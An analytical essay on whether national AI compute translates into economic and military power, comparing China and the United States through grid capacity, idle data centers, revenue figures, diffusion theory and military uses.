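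China added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, almost nine times as much as the United States. Much of it was solar and wind, which produce far less on average than their rated maximum. But even at a fifth of that maximum, the new capacity would supply 86 gigawatts. All the world's AI chips needed a little over 10 gigawatts at the start of 2026, and China's chips accounted for about 11 percent of that, or roughly 1 gigawatt.

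A shortage of electricity therefore can't explain why China has less AI compute. Plentiful power helps China use less efficient chips, such as Huawei's, but it still has to get the chips. Chip counts overstate the AI power of a country with a congested grid, as gigawatt counts do for a country that can't get chips.

### Idle machines, missing users and old chips

When governments reward construction, much of the new computing capacity can go unused, as reportedly happened in China. Local officials and investors there announced hundreds of AI data centers in 2023 and 2024. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press reports that up to 80 percent of the new capacity was unused. Renting a server with eight H100s cost 75,000 yuan a month, down from a peak of about 180,000.

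The 80 percent figure is an upper limit and has no published method. It covers only new facilities, so it doesn't directly conflict with the industry ministry's more recent utilization rate of 71.4 percent for all racks. Neither figure shows how many AI chips are idle today.

Many of the unused sites did not suit the work customers wanted. Some developers had no experience with AI and built for training large models just as demand was moving to inference. Others built in remote places where electricity was cheap, but the distance can slow replies to users in big cities. By late 2026 the price of an H200 server in China had roughly tripled in a year. A country can have a shortage of good, well-placed chips and a surplus of poor ones, and a national total counts both kinds together.

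A government also needs people who know how to use its chips and have access to them. Research machines have strict access rules, and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that a place in a supercomputer ranking doesn't show that outside researchers can use the machine or that it suits AI training. Singapore has tried to avoid a skills shortage by committing S$270 million to expand its national supercomputing center and related training, and it aims to have 15,000 AI practitioners by 2028. CSET argues that countries behind the frontier may gain more from adopting AI quickly than from pursuing sovereignty.

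Suppose a government meets a target of 100,000 chips, but the grid can power only 60 percent of them and users keep only half of those busy. Only 30,000 chips are in use, though the official count is still 100,000.

Those chips also lose relative value quickly. The world's AI compute grew about 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, a country that buys 1 percent of the world's compute and then stops has 0.38 percent after a year and 0.06 percent after three. This matters a great deal to a country that bought the chips to keep up with a rival, but hardly at all for running a tax office's chatbot, because the chips still do the same work. A long construction delay does less damage than these numbers suggest if the buyer orders its chips last, since it can then get newer ones.

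### What a modest stock can buy

The usual reply to these objections is that a country can benefit without keeping up with the leaders. Woodward and Rogoyski think that countries starting with little can't train frontier models. But they think "inference sovereignty", or running good models on machines the state controls, costs only tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

To check that estimate roughly, suppose a government has 500,000 officials who each use 100,000 tokens in an eight-hour working day, or 50 billion tokens in total. ChinaTalk's figures for China implied that an H100 processes between 0.8 million and 12.5 million tokens an hour, depending on the model and the kind of work, so the government would need between 500 and 7,800 H100s. Woodward and Rogoyski put a cluster of 100,000 GPUs at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, so these would cost between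 $15 million and $390 million. Officials who ran agents all day would need many more chips.

With those chips and a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, the government could have kept working through the 19 days when Fable 5 was unavailable, though with a weaker model. That model may be good enough to sort security alerts or review code, but it may not be good enough to defend against an attacker with a frontier model. The best open-weight model tested in July was well behind American ones at cyberattacks, and presumably also at finding the flaws that defenders need to fix.

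The fallback also has a political weakness. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and in July 2026 there were reports that the US government was considering restricting access to them. The Chinese government could also stop its companies from releasing new ones. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights, along with the machines to run them, because nobody can remotely withdraw a file that a government already holds.

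Public research is the most straightforward reason for a government to own chips. If all 6,128 H200s in Japan's ABCI 3.0 ran for a year, they would provide about 54 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek needed 2.8 million GPU-hours on chips of similar speed for the final training of its V3 model. ABCI could complete about 19 runs of that size a year or, more usefully, thousands of small experiments that no company would pay for. A government could rent the same hours from a cloud provider, but in a shortage universities would have to outbid AI companies for them.

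The effect on bargaining power is harder to judge. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that a small pool of compute, shared among several countries, can make their rules credible and their dependence on suppliers reversible, because a supplier can ignore a customer that has no alternative. For example, if losing access to American models would cost a country $10 billion a year, and a domestic fallback would prevent 60 percent of that loss, a cutoff would cost the country $4 billion a year instead, and it could refuse demands it would otherwise have had to accept.

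This kind of leverage lets a country hold out for a while in a dispute, but not make demands of its own, and a long dispute would also stop the supply of new chips. ASML gives the Netherlands more power over the United States than any number of imported GPUs could. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which countries identify where they depend on others, then diversify suppliers and form alliances where that is feasible.

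Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny civilian GPS in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite their decades-long alliance. But Galileo's satellites last for more than a decade and Europe makes them itself, whereas a national stock of AI chips needs replacing every few years, and the replacements usually come from the same American company.

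## Does computing power become economic and military power?

Political scientists were adding up the ingredients of national power long before AI chips existed. Their best-known index is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which dates from 1963. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* provides the data for every year from 1816 to 2022. The index takes a country's share of the world total for six things and averages the shares:

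CINC = (total population + urban population + iron and steel production + energy use + military spending + military personnel) ÷ 6

A country with 20 percent of the world's steel production and 10 percent of everything else scores 11.7 percent.

In the 1980s the index ranked the Soviet Union above the United States. The Soviet Union had more soldiers and made more steel, but its economy was much smaller, and the country broke up in 1991. The index also put China ahead of the United States in 2007, by 19.9 percent to 14.2 percent, although the American military was still far stronger.

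The choice of components can decide the ranking. Adding AI compute as a seventh component, with shares of 72 percent for the United States and 10 percent for China, would change those 2007 scores to 22.5 percent for the United States and 18.4 percent for China. This calculation mixes data from different decades, so it doesn't show which country is stronger. A single data error can matter as much as the choice of components. A typing error in the 2000 figure for Russia's military personnel raised the country's score from 0.05 to 0.11 until Correlates of War corrected it.

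### Gross and net resources

In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley argued that indices like CINC mismeasure power because they count gross resources. A large population produces a lot, but the state also has to feed, police and protect it. A country can use against a rival only the resources left over. Beckley's example is 19th-century China, which had a far larger population and economy than Britain and still lost the Opium Wars.

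Beckley's rough measure of net resources is GDP multiplied by GDP per person. Suppose one country has a GDP of $10 trillion and a billion people, and another has $5 trillion and 100 million people. The second country has an economy half as large, but it scores 2.5 times as high because it produces five times as much per person.

If a country lost the poorest half of its people, who produced a tenth of its GDP, its score under the formula would rise by 62 percent. It's hard to believe that the country would be that much more powerful. But the distinction between gross and net still makes sense without the formula, and it applies well to chips. A national chip count is a gross figure because it includes chips that have no electricity, chips that foreign companies rent, and chips that the country needs to keep its existing online services running. A government could redirect that last group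 in an emergency, but only by shutting down services that its own economy uses.

### The deployment argument

Chinese models are only months behind American ones, but RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that total compute would matter even if the models were equally good. It compares chips to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many copies or try out many new designs.

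A RAND commentary compares AI systems to virtual employees, whose number depends on a country's compute. With "roughly 10 times more compute capacity than China", the United States can put proportionally more of them to work on drug discovery, logistics or AI research. But the commentary's own chart shows the United States with 77 percent of the world's compute and China with 12 percent, a 6.4-fold lead that is close to the current sevenfold lead.

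The American lead in running agents is probably larger than that, because the United States has more of the newest chips. At the rates in the AA-AgentPerf test, 100,000 GB300s could run 5.75 million coding agents at once, compared with 140,000 on the same number of H200s.

The argument is weakest where it infers the value of agents from their number. Companies will give agents the most valuable work first, so each additional agent should add less than the one before. If output grew with the square root of the number of agents, ten times as many agents would produce only about 3.2 times as much. Nobody has measured the real relationship for a whole economy.

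### Users and revenue in 2026

Chinese companies have attracted many users despite a shortage of chips. *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, 张's account of an Epoch AI report, puts monthly users at about 380 million for ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, 170 million for Alibaba's Qwen and 130 million for DeepSeek. Casual chat takes little compute, so these numbers are a poor test of RAND's argument.

Revenue is a better measure of AI use, because customers pay more for heavier use. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, based on a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12.

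| Company | Annualized AI revenue, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

The research firm Rhodium Group reached nearly the same total, $10.7 billion for seven Chinese companies, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). This agreement provides weaker confirmation than independent estimates would, because both totals probably rely on the same disclosures. The company figures in China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) match Epoch AI's except for DeepSeek, which Rhodium puts at $500 million.

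Having 10 percent of the revenue and 10 percent of the world's compute does not show that revenue is proportional to compute, because the two percentages measure different things. The revenue figure compares six Chinese companies with two American ones and leaves out Google. The ByteDance and Alibaba figures mainly cover sales of access to models, so they miss what AI adds to advertising and other businesses. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* points out that Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

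Prices also differ a lot. Z.ai's chatbot subscription costs 79 yuan a month, or about $12, while ChatGPT Plus costs $20. The gap for developers has been much wider. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* found in early 2025 that DeepSeek charged about 4 percent of OpenAI's price for a comparable reasoning model. If Chinese companies charged a third as much on average for the same work, 10 percent of the revenue would mean about 30 percent of the work.

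Z.ai is the clearest case of revenue growing independently of chips. Its annualized revenue rose about 22-fold, from $74 million in January 2026 to $1.6 billion in August, while China's official compute total was growing about 1.9-fold a year. Z.ai may have obtained a larger share of the country's chips, but better models and higher demand must explain much of the increase.

Open weights weaken the link further, because anyone with chips can run an open Chinese model and sell access to it. On August 26, Z.ai put its GLM 5.3 Flash on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models. By September 15, the model had 26 other sellers there, eight of them charging less than Z.ai. Z.ai's share of the model's traffic fell from 88 percent to 22 percent, though total use rose by 17 percent. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8 percent of what customers spend on its models.

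The evidence for the deployment argument is mixed. RAND expected China's shortage of compute to limit its influence abroad, yet Evli's *Do Chinese AI models threaten Anthropic* (2026) cites Bloomberg figures showing that Chinese models' share on OpenRouter rose from about 20 percent to 48 percent in a year. Chinese models can run on other countries' chips, but whoever owns those chips collects most of the money. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch models. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, which uses American companies' spending records, found no visible effect from Chinese models on how many businesses use OpenAI or Anthropic.

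Companies spend heavily on compute before it brings in revenue. Rhodium expects Chinese companies to invest about $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, more than ten times the revenue it estimates. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had combined free cash flow of minus 16 billion yuan in the first half of the year, down from 170 billion yuan a year earlier.

### Spreading a technology through an economy

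Even $105 billion is only about a third of a percent of American GDP. If AI makes a country richer, most of the gain will come from what other businesses do with it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding bases his theory of national power on this point. In his Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) distinguished innovation capacity, the ability to make breakthroughs, from diffusion capacity, the ability to spread them through the economy. He argued that diffusion is often the better guide to long-term growth, and that growth has determined which great powers rise.

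Ding's main cautionary example is the Soviet Union, whose technological strength analysts overestimated after the Second World War because they looked at its inventions. For example, Soviet engineers helped pioneer continuous casting, which turns molten steel directly into slabs, but in the 1980s Soviet mills used it for a far smaller share of their steel than Japanese mills did. CINC included the tonnage of steel produced but not the method used to make it.

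Diffusion can be slow even in a country that is good at it. Ding told South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026) that electricity raised American productivity only about four decades after the first dynamo, because it needed complementary inventions such as steam turbines. He expects AI to be a "diffusion marathon" with no finish line. People who expect AI to automate research, including the complementary inventions it needs, have reason to think it will spread faster. If it does, an early lead in compute would be worth much more.

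Ding found that China was much better at innovation than at diffusion. He sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into two groups and averaged each country's rankings.

| Average world ranking | Innovation | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |

These rankings predate ChatGPT, and part of the testimony is now out of date. Ding repeated a judgment that China trailed by "years, not months" in language models, and the gap is now months. A wrong forecast about models doesn't refute a theory about adoption, but it is a reason to look for newer evidence.

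Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 31.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI in the first quarter of 2026. The United States ranked 21st despite its lead in compute, while the UAE ranked first at 70.1 percent. A country's chip count is a poor predictor of adoption, at least among individual users, because people can use models that run abroad.

CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares the two countries using Microsoft's AI usage rates from November 2025, which were 26.3 percent for the United States and 15.4 percent for China. Because China has far more people, these rates still implied more users there, with 150 million in China and 58 million in the United States.

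The Chinese figure is probably much too low. Microsoft extrapolates from activity on its own platforms, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage of parts of China is limited. Doubao alone has more than twice as many monthly users as Microsoft's estimate implies for the whole country. The Doubao figure is more recent and includes children and retired people, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. If 380 million is roughly right, a larger share of people may well use AI in China than in the United States.

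Neither figure measures how much use people get from AI, so someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe counts the same as an engineer who runs agents all day.

China's government has put more emphasis on industry. Chan told a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology and aren't aiming for artificial general intelligence. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that cheap open models help Chinese factories, logistics networks and robot makers adopt AI, and that their use produces data for further improvements. A RAND study of 1,181 AI developers, described in Zhou's *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (2026), found Chinese companies more concentrated in robotics, manufacturing and transport, and American ones in software, health care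 and cybersecurity. But a count of companies, like a count of chips, doesn't measure how much they produce.

RAND and Ding describe different bottlenecks, and the price of compute helps show which one a country faces. If chips are cheap to rent and many sit idle, as in parts of China in early 2025, more chips will add little until businesses find uses for them. If prices are rising quickly, as they were for H200 servers in China by late 2026, users already want more compute than they can get. RAND's deployment argument therefore describes China's situation better now than when it was published.

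### Military uses

Ding said that his argument applies less to military power, where being first can matter more. The US government cited military planning and weapons development among its reasons for the 2022 chip controls. But military uses of AI vary widely in how much compute they need.

Intelligence analysis runs in data centers. The American military's Maven system searches satellite images, drone video and other data for possible targets. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at CSET, reported in 2024 that an Army team of about 20 people using Maven could match the work of about 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The gain came from AI, but also from combining data and from years of exercises. The report did not include a chip count.

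Using AI to read messages for an intelligence agency may take little computing power by national standards. If a model read a billion messages a day, at 100 tokens each, it would need between 330 and 5,200 H100s at the rates implied by ChinaTalk's estimates. China has hundreds of times that many, so America's larger total wouldn't give it much of an advantage in this task.

Data centers also help with planning and simulation, because a computer can try many versions of a battle. Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The speed is the researchers' own claim, and it doesn't show whether the assessments were good.

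Cyber operations probably gain the most from additional chips, because AI agents can attack many targets at once and keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Defenders can use agents to find and fix the same flaws, so the outcome depends partly on who has more compute. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's Claude model to attack about 30 organizations, with AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. A few of the attacks succeeded. The computing power behind them would be listed under the United States in any chip count.

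Drones need very little compute. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said it had found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer smaller than a credit card, in a Russian attack drone. A mid-range version performs about 50 trillion 8-bit operations a second, a fortieth of an H100's speed. The computers in 100,000 such drones would add up to 2,500 H100e. Each computer has a total processing performance of about 400, far below the 1,600 at which US performance-based export limits begin, although separate sanctions ban sales to Russia.

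These small chips can still change a battle. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Using the midpoints of those ranges, each hit takes an average of about 1.3 drones instead of nearly seven. Missile guidance needs even less computing power and worked for decades before AI accelerators existed.

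There is little public evidence on whether having more AI compute than an opponent helps a state win a war or a dispute. Neither the American nor the Chinese military publishes how many AI accelerators it uses. The documented cases involve faster analysis or cheaper attacks, and none shows a state winning because it had more compute.

### Can a government use private chips?

Most American AI chips belong to a few hyperscalers, so the US government usually has to buy access. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If the full $800 million were spent renting H100s at $2 an hour, it would pay for about 46,000 of them for a year, or 0.3 percent of American compute at the end of 2025. The military also has other cloud contracts and classified spending, so its real share is higher, but outsiders don't know by how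 much.

Companies can refuse military work. Google decided in 2018 not to renew its Maven contract after employees protested, and other companies continued the work. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses of its models, but Anthropic wouldn't permit their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put government orders first, but then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within days. In both disputes the government had another supplier. It would have far fewer options if all the large chip owners refused together.

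The Defense Production Act might let a president give the government priority over commercial customers in a war, but its documented use for AI is much milder. The October 2023 executive order used it to make developers report large training runs. The military also couldn't move classified work into an ordinary commercial data center as soon as a war began, because that work needs isolated networks and staff with security clearances. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models showed that stopping a model is easier than commandeering one.

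Beijing has broader legal powers. A 2010 law lets the state requisition civilian property for national defense, and a 2017 law requires companies to assist its intelligence agencies. No well-documented case exists of the Chinese military taking over a commercial AI cluster, so it is unclear how quickly this would work. The laws would also be of little use for chips in Malaysia or Norway. ChinaTalk estimates that more than a third of the compute available to Chinese companies is abroad, where the host government or the American owner could cut off access before Beijing could use it.
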